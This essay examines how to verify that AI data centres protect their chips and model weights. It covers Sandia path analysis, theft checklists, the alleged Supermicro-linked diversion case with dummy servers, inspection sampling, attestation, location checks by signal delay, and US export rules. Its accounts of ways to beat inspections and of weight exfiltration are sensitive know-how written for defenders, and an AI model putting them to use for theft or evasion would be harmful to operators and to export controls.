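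A path to the chips passes through one element in each layer. A typical nuclear facility has hundreds of such paths to its nuclear material. A thief also has to get out, possibly by another route, so the number of complete paths is the square of the number of ways in (20 ways in make 400 paths). At nuclear sites, analysts sometimes ignore the way out and check only whether the guards would stop the thieves before they remove the material from its place. This test seems stricter than necessary for chips, because an operator loses very little if its guards stop a loaded van at the gate.

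For each path, the auditor asks whether detection comes early enough for the guards to arrive before the thieves have finished. An alarm that goes off as the van pulls away is useless, however reliable the sensor. Matter calls the last sensor that still leaves the guards enough time the critical detection point. The chance of interruption is the chance that at least one sensor up to and including that point detects the thieves:

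chance of interruption = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₖ)

Here d₁ is the chance that the first sensor on the path detects them, d₂ the chance for the second, and so on up to sensor k at the critical detection point. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that all of these sensors miss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a path into a data hall has three sensors:

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the thieves still need after passing it |
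|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 12 minutes |
| Outer door | 0.7 | 9 minutes |
| Data hall | 0.8 | 6 minutes |

If the guards reach the hall five minutes after an alarm, all three sensors are early enough, and the chance of interruption is

1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.97

If the guards take seven minutes, an alarm from the hall comes too late to matter, so only the first two sensors count:

1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85

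The thieves' chance of finishing undisturbed has risen from 3 to 15 per cent, although the equipment is unchanged. If the guards take ten minutes to arrive, only the fence sensor detects the thieves early enough, and the chance of interrupting them is 50 per cent.

A barrier gives the guards more time only if thieves reach it after passing a sensor. If the operator puts the racks in locked cages that take two minutes to open, the thieves need eight minutes after passing the hall sensor. Guards who take seven minutes then arrive in time again, and the figure returns to 0.97. Adding two minutes of fencing in front of the first sensor would not help, because no alarm would have gone off yet. An auditor should therefore check which sensor comes before each barrier.

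The guards also have to win once they arrive. Matter multiplies the chance of interruption by the chance that the guards then gain control of the intruders:

chance of stopping the theft = chance of interruption × chance that the guards prevail

If the guards win nine times out of ten, the two sites in the example score 0.87 and 0.77. But data-centre guards are often unarmed, and their chance against an armed gang may be much lower. The site then depends on the local police. If the police take twenty minutes to arrive, none of the three sensors detects the gang early enough, and the chance of interruption in the example is zero. The operator can do little about this except add delay.

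A site's overall score is the score of its weakest path. Suppose that path runs through the loading bay, which has only two sensors that count, with detection chances of 0.5 and 0.6. The chance of interruption there is 0.8 and the site's overall score is 0.72, and better sensors at the front door wouldn't change that score.

### How far to trust the result

The course material calls the multiplication "now-discredited" for real evaluations and keeps it for teaching. Professional analysts take a weak path, add the details of a particular attack, and test it with a tabletop model, a computer simulation or a mock attack team. One likely reason is that the two chances depend on each other. Guards who arrive with several minutes to spare can gather and plan, while those who arrive in the last thirty seconds have to deal with the thieves one at a time.

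The formula for interruption has a related weakness, since it holds only if the sensors fail independently. If all three tended to fail together, for example because they shared a power supply, the chance of detection could be as low as 0.8, which is the chance with the best sensor alone. An auditor should therefore find out what the sensors have in common before using the formula.

Even so, an auditor can measure most of the inputs cheaply. Suppose testers walk past the hall sensor 20 times and it raises the alarm 16 times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 0.56 to 0.94. Across that range, the chance of interrupting the theft varies only between 0.93 and 0.99, because thieves must first pass two other sensors. The auditor can time the guards with a stopwatch and permission to set off an alarm. Matter insists on measurements from the site itself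 rather than typical values from a database, and an auditor at a data centre has no good reason to skip them. How often the guards would defeat the thieves is harder to measure and may require a mock attack.

Gordon and Wyss (2005), also of Sandia, describe the chance that a system defeats an attack as "well understood in practical applications of physical security". This is good support for Scher and Thiergart's belief that an auditor may easily confirm a site's protection against chip theft, at least when the thieves are outsiders in a hurry. The support is weaker when the thief is a technician who works in the hall every day.

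### Force, stealth and insiders

British government guidance treats open and covert attacks separately. Against theft by force, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA)'s *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) recommends the approach described above, in which the operator deters attackers, detects them as early as possible and delays them until help comes. Against covert attackers such as spies, NPSA recommends barriers, access controls and detection, all as close to the asset as possible. Delay matters much less here, because a person who expects to go unnoticed isn't trying to finish before guards arrive.

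NPSA adds that the second approach can help against insiders. A technician who plans to steal chips enters through the gate with a valid pass, so a fence sensor does not help, but a camera at the rack or a search at the hall door might. The Sandia course also treats lone insiders separately from the path calculation. Analysts assess each type of employee by hand, because an insider's knowledge, access and authority may remove several layers of protection at once.

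The auditor's checklist has to cover both kinds of theft.

| Item | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Perimeter | Whether fences, walls and gates have working sensors; whether grilles cover the ducts and locks secure the cable chambers |
| Entry controls | Whether each pass opens only the doors its holder needs; whether former staff still have valid passes; whether guards search people and vehicles on the way out |
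| Cameras | Whether they cover the hall exits, storeroom and loading bay; whether they are recording; how long the operator keeps the footage |
| Guard response | How long guards take to reach the hall at night; what they may do when they get there; how long the police take |
| Removal of failed parts | Whether every chip that left has a repair record and a receipt from whoever took it |
| Staff vetting | Who checked the backgrounds of employees, guards and contractors, and how recently |
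| Stock records | Whether the serial numbers in the hall and storeroom match the deliveries, less whatever has left |

The first four items mostly concern intruders, and the auditor can test them on the spot. NPSA's advice on ducts is specific to data centres, which need large cooling systems. NPSA recommends grilles on any duct big enough for a person, and mesh on smaller ones through which somebody could pass equipment out of a secure area. It also says operators should give prospective customers security details under a non-disclosure agreement when bidding for a contract, so a company that rents space can do part of this audit before it signs.

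Discussions of theft usually pay too little attention to failed parts. If a site with 100,000 chips replaces 3 per cent of them a year, about eight chips legitimately leave the building every day. At $30,000 each, a year's worth would cost $90 million to replace. Some are beyond repair, but a guard at the door can't tell which. The auditor can sample repair records and trace each chip to the manufacturer or recycling firm, asking the recipient for its receipt as well as checking the operator's copy.

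Records need to identify individual parts. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs*, a US Customs supervisor allegedly took processors, memory and drives out of Homeland Security computers and replaced them with inferior ones, at an estimated cost of $105,800. These were office machines worth far less than AI servers, but a simple count would have missed the theft because every computer was still in place. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes that AI chips often have a serial number burned into them that an inspector can read both from the outside and through software. This kind of substitution should therefore be easier to catch with AI chips.

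Vetting is the weakest item on the list. The auditor can confirm that somebody ran the checks, but that is weak evidence of what an employee will do two years later if offered money. For chips, the exit search and the stock records give the operator two more chances to catch an insider whom the vetting missed.

### Where thieves have taken chips

Most of the recent publicly known thefts took place outside data centres, many of them on the road. NBC reported in October 2026 that thefts of AI data-centre equipment in transit had caused more than $100 million in losses since June (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*). NBC identified about two dozen such thefts across the United States since 2025. In one, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a data-centre campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer turned up in a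 lot a few days later without its pallets of equipment, worth $13 million. The head of operations at CargoNet, which tracks cargo theft, told NBC that single shipments worth more than $30 million had gone missing.

Reports of individual cases are often incomplete. Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*, describes six pallets that a truck collected in Oakland on 29 August for delivery to Fort Worth. Investigators reportedly traced the truck through several long stops before losing track of it in San Bernardino County, in Southern California. Police confirm that they are investigating a grand theft, but have not confirmed the load's value or named its owner. Brink also mentions reports of nearly $111 million in stolen data-centre freight. That figure probably overlaps with NBC's, so adding the two would count some thefts twice.

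The technology site TechSpot describes two cases in California in which cars hit vehicles escorting trucks, and the trucks then disappeared with their drivers. The account comes from Gerardo Pachuca, a freight-security consultant whom NBC also quoted. *Wired* magazine could not verify the two incidents, although two other people in the industry had heard of such attacks. Thieves seem to use deception more often than force. They pose as a legitimate haulier, collect the load and never deliver it.

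CargoNet's figures suggest that thieves are targeting more valuable cargo. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that CargoNet recorded 3,854 cargo thefts in 2024 and 3,594 in 2025, while the average value stolen rose from about $200,000 to almost $275,000. In the most recent quarter for which TechSpot had figures, the number of thefts was down 26 per cent on a year earlier but their total value had more than doubled, so the average theft was worth at least 2.7 times as much. These figures cover all kinds of cargo, including metals, so data-centre equipment explains only part of the change.

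Chips have also been stolen from warehouses. In December 2024 thieves took more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from one in California, within a day of their scheduled delivery to the server maker Supermicro. During 2025 the police in Fremont and Union City, two towns near Silicon Valley, investigated burglaries in which thieves took more than $7.5 million worth of Nvidia products. Brink doesn't identify the burgled premises as data centres.

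None of these reports describes a theft from a working AI data centre. This is only weak evidence that such sites are hard to steal from, because small thefts by insiders may not become public. Journalists who cover freight crime hear about missing lorries, but an operator whose technician steals two servers has good reason to keep it quiet. Thieves have stolen from other kinds of data centre, including about 600 bitcoin-mining computers from sites in Iceland in late 2017 and early 2018. Police arrested a security guard among the suspects. Mining computers usually weigh a few kilograms each, so they are much easier to carry off than an AI rack.

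The Sandia method also helps explain why the road attracts thieves. Matter treats a vehicle carrying nuclear material as a "moving facility", which needs the same detection, delay and response as a fixed one but has less room for them. The driver and escorts do much of the detecting, which is a serious weakness if the driver is one of the thieves. The trailer has to be fairly light, so it can't delay anyone for long. The guards are whoever is travelling with it. In the Oakland case, two weeks passed between the load being collected and the police receiving a complaint.

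An audit of the building covers chips from the time the operator signs for them until it signs them out again. A site could pass with excellent scores even if its suppliers regularly lost large numbers of its chips before delivery. An auditor who wants to include deliveries has to ask who carries the chips, who is responsible for them on the way, and whether the manufacturer's list of serial numbers matches what arrived. Chips sent out for repair need the same checks.

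The building audit also depends on the guards wanting to stop the theft. If the operator's managers or the host country's government order the chips to be removed, the guards will allow it.

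## Checking that the operator has not moved the chips

Diversion means moving chips to a forbidden place, or putting them to a forbidden use, with the consent of the operator or its government. A site's score for resisting theft is not evidence for or against diversion, because the operator can let the chips out.

The nuclear field treats the two problems separately. Each state is responsible for physical protection, which means guarding its nuclear material against thieves and saboteurs with methods like the one Sandia taught. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards to check that the state itself has not taken material to make weapons. They count items, measure samples, seal containers and run their own cameras.

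An operator's stock list is useful in a theft audit, because a false list would mostly harm the operator. The list can be poor evidence in a diversion audit, where the operator is the suspect and also supplies the repair records, the camera footage and the guards' account of who left the building.

### The Supermicro-linked case

The most detailed public example is a criminal case in New York that is still under way. On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang ran the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to send servers to China without the export licences required by US law.

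According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the orders for the servers came from a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. Supermicro shipped the servers, often assembled in the United States, to its Taiwan site and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Prosecutors allege that a logistics firm there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while false documents named Company-1 as the end user.

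The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers bought by Company-1 went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which it gives a figure for diversion. At $280,000 for an eight-chip server, the price in the Californian smuggling case, that would be about 1,800 servers and more than 14,000 chips. The $510 million is about five times the value of all the thefts in transit that NBC counted between June and October 2026. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often mistake this for the amount diverted.

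Supermicro's compliance staff suspected a problem as Company-1's orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment. Chang then allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what the auditors could access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

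The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, for the inspections. Supermicro's auditors saw some in a rented warehouse in August 2025. Before a visit by the US Department of Commerce that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them onto dummies and boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun also made false statements to the visiting official, according to the indictment.

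Prosecutors don't say what the inspectors checked. The defendants' work with the hair dryer suggests that they expected the inspectors to open boxes and read serial numbers, but not to switch anything on. The Justice Department describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, so the official may not have been fooled. But the August audit came about three months after the $510 million shipments, too late to stop them even if it had exposed the dummies.

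AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His plea makes the general account more credible, though it does not prove the case against anyone else. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026) because of a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro. Chang is still at large.

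On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. They accuse Shao of financing server purchases for the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its customers, and of arranging the onward shipments. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes Shao as another fugitive. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

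Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Supermicro told Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls, and its chief executive has since argued that the men deceived the company too. In a separate case, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The nine reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees.

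Megaspeed had already failed a much simpler check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside certain boxes during a site visit. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in July 2025 (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Senators were sceptical of Huang's testimony as a whole, but the rule behind this decision is good. An inspector who may not open a box should count its contents as missing, without having to prove where they went. Nvidia could enforce that rule only by refusing future sales, which did nothing about the chips it had already supplied.

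### How many chips to check

An inspector can't examine every chip at a large site by hand, so the usual answer is a random sample. Suppose an operator declares *N* chips, *m* of them are missing, and the inspector asks to see *n* chips chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one gap is approximately

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, each random check has a 1 per cent chance of finding a gap. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If only 100 chips are missing, this formula gives about 2,995 checks for the same 95 per cent chance. The exact figure is nearer 2,950, because the formula allows for repeat checks of the same chip, which the inspector can avoid.

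| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The number of checks an inspector needs depends mainly on how small a diversion they have to catch, and hardly at all on the size of the site. Finding a 1 per cent shortfall takes about 300 checks whether the operator has declared 100,000 chips or a million. For nuclear material, the IAEA set a threshold by defining a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country would need for its first bomb. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI chips. A morning of checks is enough to detect the removal of 10,000 chips from one site for a secret training run. If an operator could take 100 chips from each of a hundred sites, inspectors would need about 2,950 checks at a single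 site to be fairly sure of catching it there, though they could also spread their checks over all the sites.

The sample must be random, which is easy to get wrong because chips are grouped in servers. The inspector should choose 300 separate servers rather than check every chip in 38 eight-chip servers. The second method involves less walking and covers 304 chips, but if the operator removed whole servers, those checks are only as informative as 38, and the chance of finding a 1 per cent shortfall drops from 95 to about 32 per cent. The operator must not learn the choice in advance, or it can move chips to wherever the inspector is going to look.

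An operator with two sites might show the same chips at both. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting the sites at the same time, or by recording an identity for each chip that the operator cannot transfer to another chip.

A gap may also be due to a repair rather than a diversion. The site in the last section, with 100,000 chips, loses about eight a day to failures. If a repair takes two weeks, about 115 chips are legitimately absent at any time, and a sample of 2,950 would include three or four of them. The inspector would have to trace each one to the repair firm before ruling out diversion. When fewer than a few hundred chips are missing, the inspector would therefore spend most of the effort explaining gaps, and a patient operator could hide a small diversion among its repairs.

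All these figures assume that the inspector recognises a missing chip when the sample lands on one. If the operator has put a dummy in its place, that may not be true. Let *s* be the chance that the check exposes a dummy. The formula becomes

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − s × m/N)ⁿ

With 1,000 dummies among 100,000 chips, an inspector needs about 600 checks instead of 300 if the check exposes half of the dummies it is used on, and about 3,000 if it exposes a tenth. If the check can't tell a dummy from a working chip, *s* is zero and the inspector has no chance of finding a gap. Checking all 100,000 would confirm only that the operator has that many objects with the right labels.

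The alleged warehouse scheme was vulnerable in the opposite way. If every server in the room was a replica, one effective check would have exposed it, and even if half had been real, five such checks would have had a 97 per cent chance of success. Checking is difficult in practice because an eight-chip server draws about ten kilowatts, much more than an ordinary wall socket supplies. An inspector who wants to switch on boxed servers needs a test bench with suitable power and cooling, or must have a few chosen boxes taken to a data centre under guard. Either option costs very little compared with half a billion dollars of equipment.

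Safeguards inspectors often combine a quick test of many items with a slow, accurate test of a few. At a data centre, they might read the serial numbers of 3,000 chips to find empty slots. To find dummies, they might make 300 of those chips, chosen at random, run a calculation that a cheaper processor couldn't finish in time.

### Identities, seals and cameras

An operator can move a serial number sticker from one chip to another. The number burned into many AI chips is harder to move, but software between the chip and the inspector can report any number the operator chooses. A secret key stored inside the chip is more reliable. The inspector sends a new random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's list. The operator can't reuse an old answer because the random number changes each time. Attestation also relies on this ability,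 with the chip signing a statement about the software it is running.

If chips can reliably identify themselves by signing a challenge with a built-in key, sampling becomes almost unnecessary, because a computer can check all 100,000 chips in an afternoon. However, boxed chips can't respond until somebody powers them up, and broken chips may never respond. A state with a good laboratory might also extract a chip's key and put it in a different device. Even without extracting the key, an operator could install a dummy device that forwards the inspector's challenge to the real chip in another country and returns a valid signature. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network during the test, or detect it by timing the reply.

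Tamper-evident seals let inspectors rely on the results of earlier inspections. After testing a server, an inspector closes it and fits a seal with a pattern that is hard to copy, such as a loop of optical fibre cut at random. If the seal is intact six months later, the contents are probably the ones the inspector tested, which makes a second test less urgent. The test has to come before the seal, because an intact seal doesn't show whether the chips were replicas when it was fitted.

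Seals suit a warehouse better than a working data hall. A site that replaces eight chips a day legitimately breaks up to eight seals a day, or about 3,000 a year, and someone the inspectors trust has to be there to replace them. Seals can also be defeated. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 designs and found ways to defeat all of them, usually quickly and cheaply. Inspectors can therefore test fewer servers when the seals are intact, but they should still test some.

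Cameras can cover the time between visits if the inspectors own them. The IAEA puts its cameras in sealed housings and has them sign their images, so that the operator cannot substitute old footage. The operator can still remove a camera, but not secretly. When Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022, the agency could no longer see the activities they had covered, but the removal was public knowledge within a day. In the Supermicro-linked case, cameras recorded the alleged relabelling, and prosecutors used the images as evidence. The images would have been more useful to an inspector who could see them before the December visit.

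### Exits and electricity

Inspectors can watch what leaves a building instead of looking at what is inside. Under START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched its gates around the clock. This monitoring had begun in 1988 under an earlier treaty and lasted until December 2009. The job was manageable because a missile stage is so large that inspectors could examine only the vehicles big enough to carry one and let the rest pass.

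The method carries over fairly well to whole servers. They are so heavy that nearly all of them leave through the loading bay, where an inspector from each side could check every pallet. It works less well for single chips, which fit in a rucksack. Exit searches would help, but the searchers would have to work for the inspectors rather than the operator. Removing chips by rucksack would at least be slow, since a cooperative employee carrying out two a day would need 500 working days to remove 1,000.

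The obvious way for an operator to hide the removal of many chips is to pass them off as failed parts. One solution is for inspectors to read the number burned into each chip at the exit and then watch a machine shred the chip. Operators would lose the value of chips that could have been refurbished, and perhaps their warranty claims, and a manufacturer that wants to study its failed chips would object.

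Watching exits helps only if the chips were in the building. In the alleged Supermicro-linked scheme, the servers went from the manufacturer to an intermediary and on to China, and there may never have been a data hall to watch. An inspector has to start from the manufacturer's list of chips and follow each one to a declared site. The list must be complete, because the inspector won't notice that a chip is missing if it was never listed.

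Inspectors can also use a site's electricity consumption to estimate how many chips it holds. This method is crude, but the result is hard to fake on paper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the site. Removing 1,000 of those chips would reduce the site's power use by about 1 per cent. Inspectors would not detect this, because a data centre's load varies by more than that as jobs start and finish. If 20,000 chips were missing, an inspector who compared the site's peak draw with its declared stock would probably notice. The operator could make up the difference with electric heaters, but it would have to pay for 26 megawatts of power, and somebody could find the heaters by looking behind the racks.

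Power demand is more useful for checking whether a buyer's story makes sense. At $280,000 a server, Company-1's purchases would come to about 8,900 servers with 71,000 chips, which would need roughly 93 megawatts to run. The estimate is rough because newer servers cost more and their chips use more power. Even so, a company operating that much equipment would have large electricity contracts and several data halls. If prosecutors are right that the leases were forged, the forger seems to have expected someone to check. An auditor should confirm the leases and electricity contracts directly with the landlord and the power company, because both keep their own records and have their own reasons to keep them accurate.

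### Locating chips by signal delay

A chip that can sign a message can also help to prove roughly where it is. A reference computer at a known place sends it a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

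If a chip's reply reaches Singapore within 5 milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip must be within 750 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Over optical fibre, which carries signals at about two thirds of the speed of light, it would take at least 26. An operator can delay replies to make its chips seem further away than they are, but it can't make a distant chip seem close. This check also catches a dummy that forwards questions to a real chip abroad, because forwarding takes time.

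The result is a circle on a map, often several hundred kilometres across. That may be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it can't show which building a chip is in, and near a border it may not even show which country. The test depends entirely on the key staying in the chip, since a thief who has extracted it can answer from wherever they like. The chip must also be switched on and connected to a network. The most secure sites may deliberately have no outside connection, because an attacker could use it too. At such a site an inspector would have to bring the reference computer into the building.

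A chip that doesn't reply could be in China, in storage, under repair or behind a badly configured firewall. If a few per cent of honest operators' chips fail to reply at any given time, a missing reply alone can't prove diversion. But inspectors can use missing replies to decide where to go next, which is valuable when they have far more sites than people.

Nvidia has had related software since December 2025. Its Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Because the tool is for customers, it is probably most useful to those who want to locate their own chips, and an operator that is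 diverting chips already knows where they are.

Even a perfect location check would not detect forbidden use. A company that is barred from owning an AI chip can often rent one over the internet while the chip stays at its recorded location. Inspectors cannot identify the customer by counting chips, checking seals or measuring signal delays. They would need the operator's customer records, or some way of checking what the chips are computing.

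### What American law requires

The Commerce Department already checks some exports after delivery. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the declared user and looks for the goods, as in the December 2025 visit to Company-1's warehouse. The department usually makes these visits because a sale looks suspicious, so they are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate how many chips are missing overall.

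The department lets some foreign data centres buy chips only if they meet security conditions. In October 2024 it opened its "validated end user" programme to them. Approved operators can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but must describe their security, keep records and admit American officials for reviews. A much wider scheme, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, would have set detailed security requirements for large foreign sites, but the government abandoned it that May, just before companies had to comply. In November 2025 the department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both meet strict security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not give those requirements in detail, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone tests the chips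 or only reads the companies' reports.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable checks on whether anyone has diverted the chip. Companies would also have to report when the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, which should include cases where the chip does not respond.

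Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as site inspections, written declarations by companies, and location signals from the chips. Much depends on which the department chooses, because they differ greatly in strength. A declaration by Company-1 would have been no more reliable than its leases. The committee's text describes the inspections as "periodic", but Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that they should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise an operator can clear away the evidence first. The alleged staging of the December visit supports this argument. But short notice alone would not be enough against an operator who always keeps a warehouse of dummies ready.

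The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm his account. Both positions may be right, because a signal that works in a demonstration may still be expensive to run across millions of chips in other people's buildings. But feasibility is probably a weaker objection than cost or customers' privacy, because timing a signed reply is simple.

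On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill takes some of its language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days, so the requirements were not yet law. They also quote Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would cover at least part of the problem of forbidden use.

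If the final text resembles the committee's, the basic mechanism would be due about the end of 2027. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more in which it may require them, so that requirement could come in late 2030. The duty applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands within a foreign country, so it mostly wouldn't cover chips already installed abroad until somebody legally moves them.

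## Why protecting model weights is harder to verify

An inspector who counts chips can rely on a simple physical fact: a chip on a ship to another country is not in its rack. Nothing similar holds for model weights. Scher and Thiergart did not explain why they expected weight security to be harder to check, but it is possible to put together a case from their report and other work on AI security. It has five premises:

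1. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so no stock count can reveal the theft.
2. Losing 1 per cent of the chips costs the operator about 1 per cent of them, while a single successful copy gives the thief the whole model.
3. The weights sit at several sites and pass through networks, suppliers and staff, so auditing one building does not settle the claim.
4. The attackers that matter include the strongest states.
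5. The controls are largely software and settings, which can change after the audit.

All five are at least partly true, but some also apply to chips, and the one about states describes the attacker rather than the weights.

### A copy leaves nothing missing

Copying the weights leaves the operator's files unchanged. An auditor can confirm that the weights are intact by computing each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. This helps against sabotage, but it doesn't reveal theft, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. Counting the copies on the operator's servers doesn't reveal theft either, because the thief's copy is stored elsewhere.

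The two leaks that RAND counted in 2024 became known because somebody published the weights. Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the weights appeared on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to belong to the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. An intelligence service that stole weights would keep its copy secret, and the developer might not learn of the theft for years, if ever.

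The size of the weights file makes it easier to protect. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and because so much data is difficult to move unnoticed. RAND adds that most people who work with the weights don't need to read the file freely, so the operator can make them use interfaces that resist copying. The model's architecture is much harder to guard, since many researchers and engineers need to know it and any of them could remember it and pass it on.

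An auditor can therefore look for signs of copying instead of the copy itself. Records of network traffic help only if they cover the exit the thief used and the thief hasn't altered them. IAPS distinguishes three kinds of exit: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the equipment, and covert channels. If the operator misses the copy on its way out, no later check of the site will reveal the theft, whereas a stock count a month later would still show that a server was missing.

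Chip counts can fail too, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro-linked case suggest. But an inspector can expose a dummy server by switching it on, and no comparable test exists for a copy of the weights in an unknown location. The closest substitute is a watermark, a hidden mark that differs between authorised copies, like the one in Mistral's leaked model. A watermark can show whose copy leaked, but only after someone finds the file.

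### One success is enough

If thieves successfully raided the site with 100,000 chips 20 times while it was in use, and took four eight-chip servers each time, the site would lose 640 chips, or 0.64 per cent of its stock. An operator who claimed that it would lose less than 1 per cent of its chips to raids like these would be right even if the guards were useless. The auditor would only have to worry about much larger raids, which are much harder to carry out.

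An operator can't shelter behind numbers in the same way when it protects weights. Let *p* be the chance that one real attempt to copy them succeeds, and suppose the operator expects *k* attempts and will accept a chance *r* of losing the weights over all of them. Then (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that every attempt fails, must be at least 1 − r. For the usual 95 per cent confidence, an auditor who relies on attack exercises alone needs *n* failures in a row, where (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.05. Taking logarithms of both conditions and eliminating *p* gives

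n = k × ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r)

For 20 real attempts, the results are as follows.

| Acceptable chance of losing the weights | Highest chance of success per attempt | Failed test attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4% | 87 |
| 20% | 1.1% | 269 |
| 5% | 0.26% | 1,169 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 5,962 |

With an acceptable risk of 5 per cent, the auditor needs about 58 failed test attacks for every real attack the operator expects. Nobody runs a thousand attack exercises with human teams, so the auditor must get most of their confidence from studying the design. The claim about small raids on chips requires no attack exercises.

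When a model is copied, the developer suffers only a partial loss, because it still has the weights and can go on serving its customers. It loses its exclusive hold on the model, which would have lost value anyway as better models appeared. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes leaks by their speed. A very fast leak is over before anyone can intervene, while one that takes days or weeks gives the operator's staff a chance to stop it. If a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth much by the time the thief has all of it.

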